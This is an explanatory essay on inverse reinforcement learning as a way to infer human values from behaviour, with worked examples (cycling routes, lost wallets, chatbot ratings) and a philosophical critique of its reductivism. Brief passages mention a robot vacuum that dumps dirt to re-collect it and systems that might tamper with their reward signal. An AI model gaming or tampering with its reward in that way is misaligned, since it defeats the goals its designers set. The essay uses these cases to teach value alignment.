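# Inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn human values, and what it leaves out of moral reasoning

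## What inverse reinforcement learning is and why it was proposed for learning values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine learning methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. People make such inferences every day. Suppose Maria cycles from work to her son's school each afternoon, either on the main road, which takes 15 minutes, or on a canal path, which takes 25. She usually takes the canal path, but when she leaves work late she takes the road and arrives before the school closes. A colleague who knows both routes could conclude, without asking her, that Maria dislikes the traffic enough to spend ten extra minutes avoiding it, but that being late for her son would bother her more than the traffic does.

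Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a person's observed behaviour to infer the reward function they seem to be pursuing. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, action or change of situation, and researchers who use IRL take those numbers to represent what the person wants.

### The parts of the model

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can over time. Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, compares this to training a puppy with treats and the occasional punishment until good behaviour gradually becomes habit. Inverse reinforcement learning is so named because it reverses this process, taking behaviour and an environment as input and producing a reward function.

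Most IRL methods model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines an MDP by five components. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which on Maria's trip is her position and the time. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as turning left towards the canal. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state. For example, if she turns onto the main road at five o'clock, a red light may or may not hold her up. The *reward function* might subtract 1 point for every minute, 15 for riding in traffic and 30 for arriving late. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies two steps ahead counts as 8.1 now. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present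 state and action, not on how Maria got there.

A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action she takes in each state, or with what probability she takes it. Hers is roughly "canal if there is time, road if there is not". The value of a policy π from a starting state is the total discounted reward that it brings on average:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

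Here γ is the discount factor, R is the reward function, and s and a are the state and action at step t. Without discounting, Maria loses 15 + 15 = 30 points on the road on an ordinary day and 25 on the canal, so the canal is better. On a late day she still loses 30 on the road, but she loses 25 + 30 = 55 on the canal, so the road is better. A reinforcement learning program given these numbers would learn Maria's policy.

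IRL starts with a record of her trips and infers the reward function from it. Her choices on ordinary days imply that the penalty for traffic is more than 10 points, and her choices on late days imply that it is less than 10 points plus the penalty for lateness. A traffic penalty of 15 and a lateness penalty of 30 fit the record, but so do 12 and 5, so an IRL method needs some further principle for choosing among the reward functions that fit.

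### Where the idea came from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998. Arora and Doshi recount that he was thinking of models of human and animal behaviour, where nobody can simply write down the reward function. He also argued that a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. If the city closes the canal path, the weights Maria puts on time, traffic and punctuality still help predict which of the remaining routes she will choose, but her habit of taking the path does not.

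The first algorithms appeared two years later in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The paper names two uses for the method, which are acquiring a skill from someone who has it and finding out what reward a natural system is pursuing. It assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, a strong assumption that later methods relaxed. The best-known early success was in acquiring a skill. Engineers used recordings of an expert helicopter pilot to infer the pilot's preferences over 24 features (measurable properties of a situation, each weighted by the reward function). They then used ordinary reinforcement learning to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

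Economists had been inferring preferences from choices for decades. In 1938 Paul Samuelson founded the theory of revealed preference. Economists could not measure the satisfaction a shopper gets from goods, so Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from purchases. Someone who buys tea when coffee was equally affordable has revealed a preference for tea. A later branch of economics, dynamic discrete choice, extended the idea to sequences of decisions under uncertainty. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that economists and computer scientists started independently but arrived at closely related equations and met some of the same difficulties.

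IRL researchers mostly want to learn preferences in order to train machines, while economists want to use them to predict what people would do under unprecedented conditions. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data could hardly show what a tax cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences instead. The team calculated that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, increase revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Such predictions depend on the assumption, which IRL shares with economics, that choices express preferences and that people pursue those preferences more or less rationally.

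### Why researchers proposed it for human values

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) took up the question of how a machine should learn right from wrong, which does not arise with helicopters or car taxes. The paper is a research agenda drawn up with input from a 2015 conference, and it was the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. It looks ahead to powerful machines that act with little supervision across many areas of life. Such machines would need goals that match human values, a requirement now known as *value alignment*, and somebody or something would have to supply those goals.

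One way to give a machine human values is to write them down as rules. Russell and colleagues imagine turning an entire body of law into a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. Even a literal translation was far beyond the technology of the time, and they thought it would work badly anyway. Legislators write for human readers, who apply a statute flexibly, case by case, and draw on background values that a machine may lack.

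Another way is to set rewards by hand, but this goes wrong even in small tasks. The agenda borrows a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, its best plan is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, repeatedly. The designer should have rewarded a clean floor instead. Arora and Doshi give the example of a self-driving car merging into motorway traffic. A reward for matching the speed of the car ahead omits other parts of a good merge, such as keeping clear of the car behind, so the designer has to keep adding and adjusting terms. Russell and colleagues also worry that very capable systems might learn to tamper with the reward signal itself.

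Examples of human behaviour are plentiful. Existing data sets record the paths of thousands of real cars on slip roads, and people keep promises, queue and help strangers without being paid to. A machine could in principle infer from this behaviour what people care about. This would be more useful than merely copying them because, as Kasenberg points out, a learner will never see a demonstration for every situation, and a robot on wheels cannot repeat the movements of a person on legs. A robot that has inferred the person's goal can look for its own way of reaching it.

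The agenda proposes IRL in a single sentence, as an approach that may prove viable. The same passage mentions other approaches, including methods modelled on how humans acquire ethical values. This caution was sensible, because the case against rules and hand-set rewards is stronger than the case for IRL. A machine that pursues a wrongly inferred reward function has the same problem as the vacuum cleaner, and its designers may find the error harder to spot because they didn't write the reward function themselves.

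### Two meanings of "values", and the charge of reductivism

The phrase "learning human values" is ambiguous. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) observe that "values" can mean either what people prefer or ethical principles that someone could reasonably defend. They stress the distinction because people come to know the two in different ways. Observation can establish a good deal about preferences, but judging whether a principle is defensible requires argument, and Kim and colleagues deny that facts about conduct alone could settle the question.

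Maria may take the canal because she likes the ducks, or because a friend was hurt on the main road and she promised her son to keep off it. The record of her trips could be the same in either case, and so could the reward function that an IRL method infers from it. But if she made the promise, she breaks it when she is late and takes the main road, and the record can't show whether she is right to do so.

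Philosophers and critics of IRL would use *moral learning* to mean coming to judge and act better in moral matters, which includes learning why an action is right. Much of it happens through *deliberation*, the weighing of reasons, conflicts and alternatives before reaching a judgement. Maria, late again, might weigh her promise against leaving a small boy waiting alone in the rain. She might decide that the promise was never meant for such days, or she might ring the school and take the canal after all. She might also come to care about something she had not cared about before, since deliberation can change a person's values as well as serve them.

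An account of morality is *reductive* if it explains moral judgement wholly in simpler terms, which for IRL are those of a reward function inferred from behaviour. A reductive explanation can be a good one, as when physicists explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules. A critic who calls IRL reductive therefore has to show that it leaves out something that matters to ethics.

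Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) try to show this in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, a direct reply to Russell and colleagues. They admire IRL's ability to generalise to situations the learner has not seen, and they think it healthy that the approach focuses on what a machine does rather than on whether it is conscious or a person. They also agree that nobody could program the whole of morality by hand. They raise the familiar complaint that a machine that observes bad conduct will learn bad conduct, but their main objection applies even to a learner that had seen the appropriate behaviour in every possible state. Such a learner, they write, "might know what to do, but not why to do it". In their view, people judge an action partly by the intention behind it, the reasons for it, the norms that apply and what the agent would have done in different circumstances. They argue that a record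 of preferences does not capture how people decide on their actions and justify them.

The objection is that even if IRL predicts conduct very well, predicting conduct doesn't amount to learning ethics. A defender's obvious first reply is to add more to the description of the state. If the state includes whether Maria has made a promise, and the system observes enough people with and without promises, the inferred reward function will include a weight for keeping one's word. That may be enough for many practical purposes. The two sides disagree about whether such a weight, however accurate, could ever amount to understanding why promises are binding.

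### Where the method stands in 2026

IRL in its original sense is used today mainly where people leave long records of their choices. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers working with Google Maps data used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Chatbot developers rely more on two other methods. In training on ratings, people, and increasingly other AI models, compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. In training on written principles, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of rules.

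The idea behind IRL has spread much further than the technique. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79 per cent never define values and 82 per cent let preferences stand in for them. The sample probably exaggerates the second figure, because the reviewers looked only at papers that cite four founding works, most of which are about training on human feedback. But the tendency is real. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) also find that preferences dominate the field's theory and practice, and they object to treating preferences as the foundation. A rater who picks one answer over another records a choice but not the reason for it, like Maria at the junction, so the charge of reductivism also applies to training by ratings.

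## How a reward function is calculated from behaviour

Suppose an analyst wants to know what people care about when they find a lost wallet. She drops 200 wallets around a city, 100 where the finder will be alone and 100 where somebody is clearly watching. The finders return 80 of the first 100 and 95 of the second. To turn these figures into a reward function, she has to decide what to record, choose the features, assume something about how people make choices, and fit the weights. She can then use the result.

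### A worked example with lost wallets

For each wallet, the analyst records a state (observed or unobserved) and an action (return or keep). She picks two features, "returned" and "returned while observed", and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them. Returning a wallet unobserved scores $w_1$, returning it while observed scores $w_1 + w_2$, and keeping it scores 0. She can set the score for keeping to 0 because only the difference between the two actions' scores affects the choice.

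Next she needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their actions. The simplest model is that people always take the best action, but it fits this data poorly. If all the finders share one reward function and never make mistakes, finders in the same condition should all do the same thing, unless returning and keeping the wallet are equally good. Some finders in each condition returned the wallet and others kept it, so the analyst would have to conclude that people are indifferent in both conditions and that a witness makes no difference, even though finders returned 15 more wallets when there was a witness.

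Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count three behavioural models as standard: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and a close relative of it, maximum causal entropy. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, better actions are exponentially more likely but people make mistakes at random:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

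Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that a person can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible afterwards. For the finder of a wallet nothing comes afterwards, so $Q^*(s,a)$ is just the reward for the action. β measures how reliably people choose the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the better action. The expression on the right is called a *softmax*.

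With β = 1, the chance of returning an unobserved wallet is $e^{w_1}/(e^{w_1}+1)$. For this to equal 0.8, $e^{w_1}$ must be 4, so $w_1$ is the natural logarithm of 4. The same step works for any group of wallets:

| Wallets | Returned | Kept | Odds of return | Inferred advantage of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved | 80 | 20 | 4 | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| Observed | 95 | 5 | 19 | ln 19 = 2.94 |
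| All, with "observed" left out | 175 | 25 | 7 | ln 7 = 1.95 |

Being seen is worth ln 19 − ln 4 = 1.56, slightly more than returning the wallet by itself. These weights make the recorded choices most probable, a criterion that Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied to longer sequences of actions. The absolute size of the weights means little, because if the analyst had assumed β = 2, every figure in the last column would be half as large and would predict the same behaviour.

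A machine that maximised this reward function would return every wallet, because returning a wallet has the higher reward whether or not anyone is watching. It would behave better than the people it learned from, whereas a machine that copied their behaviour would keep one in five unobserved wallets. The difference comes from the behavioural model, which treats 200 strangers as one person who sometimes makes mistakes. Perhaps 20 of the unobserved finders kept the wallet because they wanted the money, but Boltzmann rationality treats their choice as a mistake.

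The improvement is also fragile. Suppose an owner lives across town and the extra trip lowers the reward for returning the wallet by 1.7 points. The machine learned from people who were more honest when watched, so it would now return the wallet if somebody was watching, since 2.94 − 1.7 is positive, and keep it otherwise, since 1.39 − 1.7 is negative.

Suppose the analyst never recorded whether anyone was watching. She pools all 200 wallets and gets an estimate of 1.95, which predicts 87.5 returns per hundred in both conditions and is wrong for both. Adding a million more wallets, half of them observed, would only make the same estimate more precise. Her result cannot show people's concern about being seen, because she included no feature that could represent it.

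By luck, the machine with the poorer model would make the trip across town for every owner, because 1.95 − 1.7 is positive. If the penalty for the trip were 2.5 points, the machine would keep the wallet even in front of a witness, when most people would still return it.

So the analyst's choice of features determined which motives she could find, and even the better choice was crude. Some finders may fear the police, and others may want a friend to think well of them. To separate these motives, she would have to record who the witness was.

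### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

The wallet calculation is easy because each finder makes one choice, which has no later consequences. Usually an action's value depends partly on what it leads to, so a method has to work out long-run consequences before it can compare actions. Ng and Russell's first algorithm does this for a person whose whole policy is known. It assumes the person acts optimally and looks for reward functions that would make that policy optimal.

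Let R be a list of rewards, one for each state. Let $P_{a^*}$ be the table of transition probabilities when the person takes the observed action in every state, and $P_a$ the table for some alternative action. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative,

$$(P_{a^*} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the observed action leads, or $V = R + \gamma P_{a^*}V$. Solving for V gives $(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}R$, where I is the identity matrix, so this part of the formula turns rewards into long-run values. The first bracket compares where the observed action leads with where the alternative leads. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the observed action leads, on average, to somewhere at least as valuable as any other action would.

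Suppose a student always walks from the café to the library and then stays there. If her only other options are to stay in the café and to leave the library, the condition only requires the library's reward to be at least as high as the café's. Rewards of 10 for the library and 0 for the café satisfy it, as do 3 and 2, or 0 and 0. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that giving every state the same reward always satisfies the condition, because every action is then equally good.

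Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences of their own. They favoured reward functions under which the observed action beats the next-best one by a wide margin, and they favoured small rewards, with most states at zero:

$$\max_R \; \sum_{s} \min_{a \neq a^*} \big[(P_{a^*} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}R\big]_s \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

The first sum adds up the margins over all states. The second penalises the size of the rewards, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The optimality condition still applies, and the analyst sets an upper limit on rewards because the margins could otherwise grow without limit. This is a *linear programme*, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

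For the student, with rewards limited to between −10 and 10, the programme gives the library +10 and the café −10 when λ is below 2, and gives both 0 when λ is above 2. Her behaviour determines which place has the higher reward, but the numbers depend on the reward limits and the λ that the analyst chooses. Zhu and colleagues prove that every such problem has a threshold for λ, above which the penalty makes every reward 0.

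The method can still work well where its assumptions hold. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a grid of 256 squares, in which each move had a 10 per cent chance of going in a random direction. They gave the program the optimal policy and used it to recover the hidden rewards. The best policy under the recovered rewards matched the original on 94 per cent of squares, and the calculation took 1.65 seconds.

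The same researchers warn that the programme is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere when someone pursues several goals in turn, because the person then does different things in the same place and no single policy fits. Their remedy is to divide the record into stretches and fit a reward function to each. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a milder remedy for imperfect behaviour, a "soft-margin" version of the problem that allows violations of the optimality condition but penalises them.

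### Matching feature expectations

Four years after Ng and Russell's paper, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduced a way to learn from a demonstrator without identifying the true reward function. Abbeel and Ng gave the example of motorway driving, writing that although they could both drive, they could not confidently specify the weights in a reward function for it.

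They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where φ(s) lists the features of state s. They then defined the *feature expectations* of a policy as the discounted total of each feature that the policy produces on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the distance between the machine's feature expectations and the demonstrator's is at most ε, and the weights have a total size of at most 1, the values of the two policies differ by at most ε, whatever the individual weights are. The machine can therefore do about as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own reward function, even if that function has not been identified.

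The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms that policy by the largest margin, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It repeats these steps, each time looking for weights under which the demonstrator outperforms all the policies found so far. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator a lead of more than ε over all of them. Abbeel and Ng proved that this happens after a limited number of rounds. A person can then choose one of the policies, or the program can mix them at random in proportions that bring its performance close to the demonstrator's.

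To test the method, one of the authors drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. The program used 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. It reproduced all five styles. It used a collision weight of −0.077 for the "nice" driver, whose first priority was to avoid collisions, and +0.234 for the "nasty" driver, who tried to hit as many cars as possible.

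Two of the other driving styles led to collisions equally often. One driver kept to the right-hand verge and swerved back onto the road to hit cars, while the other stayed in the middle lane and ignored whatever was in front. The collision weight was 0.108 for the first and only 0.009 for the second, whose weights instead strongly favoured the middle lane. The program had in effect distinguished a driver who wanted to cause crashes from one who did not care about them, which is an important distinction in ethics.

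It could do so only because Abbeel and Ng had given it features for both lanes and collisions. They also chose each policy by inspection. Their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, and they say only that the weights generally make intuitive sense.

Skalse and Abate explain that a machine that only has to imitate can use the wrong reward function if the resulting behaviour is good, but a researcher who wants to find out what somebody values needs the right one. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers imitation.

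The guarantee also depends on the feature list. If the features leave out part of the true reward, the machine's performance falls short, and the shortfall grows with the largest omission. A list with a separate feature for every combination of state and action could express any reward function of states and actions, but the program would then learn nothing about situations it had not seen. Skalse and Abate cite a more alarming result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who showed that, under certain assumptions, a machine that optimises a reward function with some relevant features missing can perform arbitrarily badly on the true one.

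### Putting probabilities on reward functions

Instead of picking one reward function, an analyst can ask how probable each candidate is. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\, P(R)$$

D is the record of behaviour. P(R) is the *prior*, the probability the analyst gives to a reward function before seeing any behaviour. P(D | R) is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with that reward function would behave as recorded. ∝ means "is proportional to". A reward function ends up probable if it was plausible to begin with and predicts the record well.

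Ramachandran and Amir took the likelihood from Boltzmann rationality. They assumed that the person follows the same policy throughout, so that the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices:

$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_i \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s_i, a_i, R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s_i, a', R)}}$$

The method therefore doesn't require a complete policy, and the demonstrator can make mistakes. One odd action makes a reward function less probable but doesn't rule it out.

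The prior matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose the wallet analyst's prior for the advantage of returning an unobserved wallet is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If she sees finders return 8 wallets out of 10, the most probable advantage is 0.90. If she sees them return 80 out of 100, it is 1.31, close to the 1.39 she would get from the data alone.

The prior can also include knowledge about the setting. For an adventure game in which a player explores a dungeon, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. They also showed that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of their own. If the policy is fully known and optimal, the linear programme returns the most probable reward function under a prior in which most rewards are likely to be near zero, so its penalty on large rewards is equivalent to an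 assumption about what people want.

The calculation takes a lot of computation because the program has to work out how an ideal chooser would behave under each candidate reward function. Ramachandran and Amir's program, PolicyWalk, moves among reward functions in small random steps and works out a new optimal policy only when the old one stops being optimal. Researchers are still looking for faster methods, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a successor to PolicyWalk called ValueWalk.

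To act on the result, a machine can average the reward functions, weighted by their probability, and follow the best policy for that average. Ramachandran and Amir proved that no other policy has a smaller expected loss. If an act is equally likely to be worth 4 points or −2, the machine treats it as worth 1 and goes ahead. In a moral case, this would trouble many people, because the even chance that the act is wrong only lowers the average, and the rule doesn't require the machine to stop and ask.

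### Maximum entropy

Many different policies can produce the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng had no principled way of choosing among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed one in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Of all the ways of assigning probabilities to a person's possible paths that match the observed features, they chose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preferences beyond those that the features require. When actions have certain outcomes, this principle leads to a simple formula:

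$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f_\zeta}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{w \cdot f_{\zeta'}}}$$

Here ζ is a *trajectory*, a path from start to finish, and $f_\zeta$ is the total of each feature along it. A trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward, so trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely.

The program finds the weights by making the observed trajectories as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight, is a subtraction:

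$$\nabla L(w) = \tilde{f} - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid w)\, f_\zeta$$

The first term is the average of the features in the record, and the second is the average the model predicts with its current weights. A feature's weight goes up if people show more of it than the model predicts, and down if they show less.

The wallet example shows this on a small scale. With both weights at 0, the model predicts that finders will return 100 of the 200 wallets, including 50 of the 100 observed ones. They actually returned 175, including 95 observed ones, so the gaps are 75 and 45 and both weights must rise. The gaps close when the weight for returning reaches 1.39 and the extra weight for being observed reaches 1.56, the same values as before.

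Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. After fitting the weights to one set of trips, they predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their starting points and destinations. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one. The figure was 72.4 per cent for a model that always took the fastest route and about 77.5 per cent for versions based on Boltzmann rationality.

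The gains are modest, and the weights describe the drivers as a group. A driver who avoids a street because someone once robbed him there has a good reason, but none of the listed features represents it, so the model treats his detour as noise.

Although the formulas look alike, maximum entropy assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, while Boltzmann rationality assigns them to the actions available at each step. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two points. At the first junction, one road leads straight to the destination, and the other leads to a second junction where it splits in two. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. Boltzmann rationality gives the direct road one half and the other two routes a quarter each, because the driver chooses between two equally good roads at each junction.

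The choice of model therefore affects the inferred values. If real drivers split evenly among the three routes, an analyst who assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 would conclude that the direct road was worse by ln 2, or about 0.69 points, while one who assumed maximum entropy would conclude that the drivers liked all three equally.

When actions have uncertain outcomes, the 2008 formula is only an approximation. Ziebart later developed maximum causal entropy, which handles this case by modelling a person as valuing reward but also preferring to keep their choices varied. Skalse and Abate partly defend this assumption as psychology. A traveller could sensibly prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because the direct route is less sensitive to mistakes.

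### Neural networks and paired ratings

Researchers have since replaced the weighted sum of hand-picked features with neural networks, which can find useful combinations of raw inputs. Some networks, for example, take a map and score each place on it. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, also describe a family of adversarial methods, in which one network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the machine's while the machine learns to behave so that the network cannot tell them apart. One of these methods, GAIL, produces only a policy, while another, AIRL, also produces a reward function.

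With these methods, the analyst doesn't have to list every feature in advance, but she still decides what the network can observe. If the camera over the wallet does not show the witness, the network cannot discover the effect of being seen, just as the pooled calculation could not. The result is also harder to inspect, because a network may represent that effect with millions of numbers instead of a single weight, such as 1.56, that anyone can question.

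The reward models that developers use to train chatbots are networks of this kind, and they learn from ratings. An early and influential example is *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people watched pairs of short video clips of a machine's behaviour and chose the one they preferred. The researchers assumed that the chance of choosing a clip depends exponentially on its total reward:

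$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores, can be used to infer rewards from raters' choices between two answers. It is equivalent to Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1, and to maximum entropy IRL with two trajectories. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 80 times in 100, the inferred difference in reward is ln(80/20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compares these scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how likely one player is to beat the other.

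Under the formula, a wrong choice is almost impossible when two clips differ greatly, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. The researchers corrected for this by assuming that 10 per cent of responses were random.

For a chatbot, A and B are two answers to the same question. Developers usually start from an existing language model and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, add a small final layer that produces a single score. They adjust this reward model until its scores predict the raters' choices, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot's own probabilities to fit the ratings. Sun and van der Schaar class both procedures as IRL because both infer an objective from human choices. They add that comparisons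 are practical because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

Comparisons have the same weakness as the wallets when the record omits something that matters. Suppose one group of raters prefers a blunt answer to a tactful one 95 times in 100, and another group of the same size prefers it only 20 times in 100. If the developer does not record who gave which rating, the model is fitted to 115 votes for bluntness and 85 against. The result is an advantage of 0.30 for bluntness, a mild preference that neither group holds.

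## What experiments have recovered from moral and social behaviour

Some researchers have taken the kind of calculation used on taxi drivers' routes and applied it to choices with more moral content, such as whether to help someone when doing so would leave the helper worse off.

### An early attempt with two dilemmas

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, assumed that there is one true ethical utility function, which the machine cannot observe. They made this function part of the hidden state in a partially observable MDP, so the machine has to work it out from indirect evidence.

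The first dilemma, "Cake or Death", comes from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong. A program assigns equal probability to baking people cakes being ethical and to killing them being ethical. It can bake one cake, which scores 1 point if baking is ethical, or kill three people, which scores 3 points if killing is ethical. The wrong act scores 0. It can also ask a companion who knows the answer before acting. The program asks first because doing so is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 points on average, compared with 0.5 for baking at once and 1.5 for killing at once.

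Without the option of asking, the program would kill three people, because 1.5 is more than 0.5. Ramachandran and Amir's rule of acting on the average reward function has the same drawback. Abel and colleagues improve on that rule by giving the program a reason to find out more before it acts.

In Abel and colleagues' second dilemma, "Burning Room", a robot's owner sends it to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. It can take a short route through the flames or a long route that gives the object time to burn. If there is a fire, Abel and colleagues value the long route at 5.7 points whichever the owner cares about more, the object or the robot. The short route is worth 6.5 points if the owner cares more about the object and −11 if the owner cares more about the robot. Asking the owner subtracts 0.5 points. They conclude that the robot should ask, but the reason for asking is only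 as strong as these numbers.

Their figures support this conclusion only for some beliefs. Let p be the robot's estimated probability that the owner cares more about the object. Without discounting, the expected value of asking and then acting on the answer is 5.7(1 − p) + 6.5p − 0.5, or 5.2 + 0.8p. This exceeds the 5.7 from taking the long route without asking only if p is above 0.625. At even odds, the robot should therefore take the long route without learning what its owner cares about.

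Abel and colleagues count this as an advantage, arguing that a machine that weighs the possible harm of finding out would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to learn whether such experiments are wrong. But that is true only if the machine already assigns a high enough probability to their being very wrong.

Neither dilemma involves learning from behaviour. The researchers wrote down the candidate utility functions themselves and provided an informant who is always right. They suggested adding IRL later so that the machine could learn from demonstrations as well as answers.

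### A cooking game in which helping costs points

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) did use human behaviour. In its adaptation of the cooking video game Overcooked, two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each tries to deliver as many onion soups as possible in 60 seconds. A soup takes three onions and earns 10 points. The left-hand chef works close to the onions, while the right-hand chef has a much longer walk. The left-hand chef can save the other a trip by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but this uses time that could have gone into another soup.

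The other chef was a bot, though the participants did not know this. When it worked on the right, it used an exclamation mark to call for help each time it passed the bridge empty-handed.

The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier studies, they expected the Latino participants to share more. In the first round, when everyone played on the left, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered and White participants shared 0.14. The standard deviations, 0.28 and 0.21, were larger than the averages, so sharing varied widely within each group.

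In the second round, participants moved to the right-hand side, and half of them met a bot that gave them onions. In the third round, they returned to the left. Those who had received onions now shared about twice as many per soup as in the first round, while the others' sharing hardly changed.

The researchers trained their programs on only the first round. They split it into 2,958 short traces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. Only 476 traces, or 16 per cent, ended at the bridge. The researchers fitted one reward function to the Latino participants' traces and another to the White participants'. For comparison, they also fitted one to purely altruistic behaviour and one to purely non-altruistic behaviour.

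They used a neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL. A small network takes 18 numbers that describe the situation and produces a reward, and the program fits the network to how often the human players visited each state. The researchers chose the 18 inputs by rule of thumb and refined them based on the training results. Fourteen describe the chef's position, direction and progress towards the stove. The other four record whether there is an onion on the bridge, in the pot, in the chef's hands or in the other chef's hands.

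To compare the four reward functions, they calculated a *sharing ratio*:

$$\text{sharing ratio} = \frac{\text{average reward per step on the way to the bridge}}{\text{average reward per step on the way to the pot}}$$

The researchers took the paths from the human traces, rescaled the rewards, and then divided the average reward for steps towards the bridge by the average for steps towards the pot. For example, averages of 0.3 and 0.6 give a ratio of 0.5. The altruistic reward function had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino, White and non-altruistic ones. Even the lowest ratio was above zero, because a chef carrying an onion to the bridge passes through some of the same rewarded situations as a chef carrying one to the pot.

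The researchers then rearranged the kitchen in six ways. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three of the new layouts, more in two and about the same number in one. Without further training, the Latino reward function had a higher sharing ratio than the White one in every layout.

The last scenario used money instead of onions. At each of 100 steps, a program could keep its savings or donate 1 unit to a poorer neighbour. Each of them spent 1 unit a step, or 2 units one time in five. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the program received a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the neighbour received 2. On average, the program earned about 1.25 units a step and spent 1.2, so it had little to spare. The neighbour earned about 0.25 and would soon run out of money without help.

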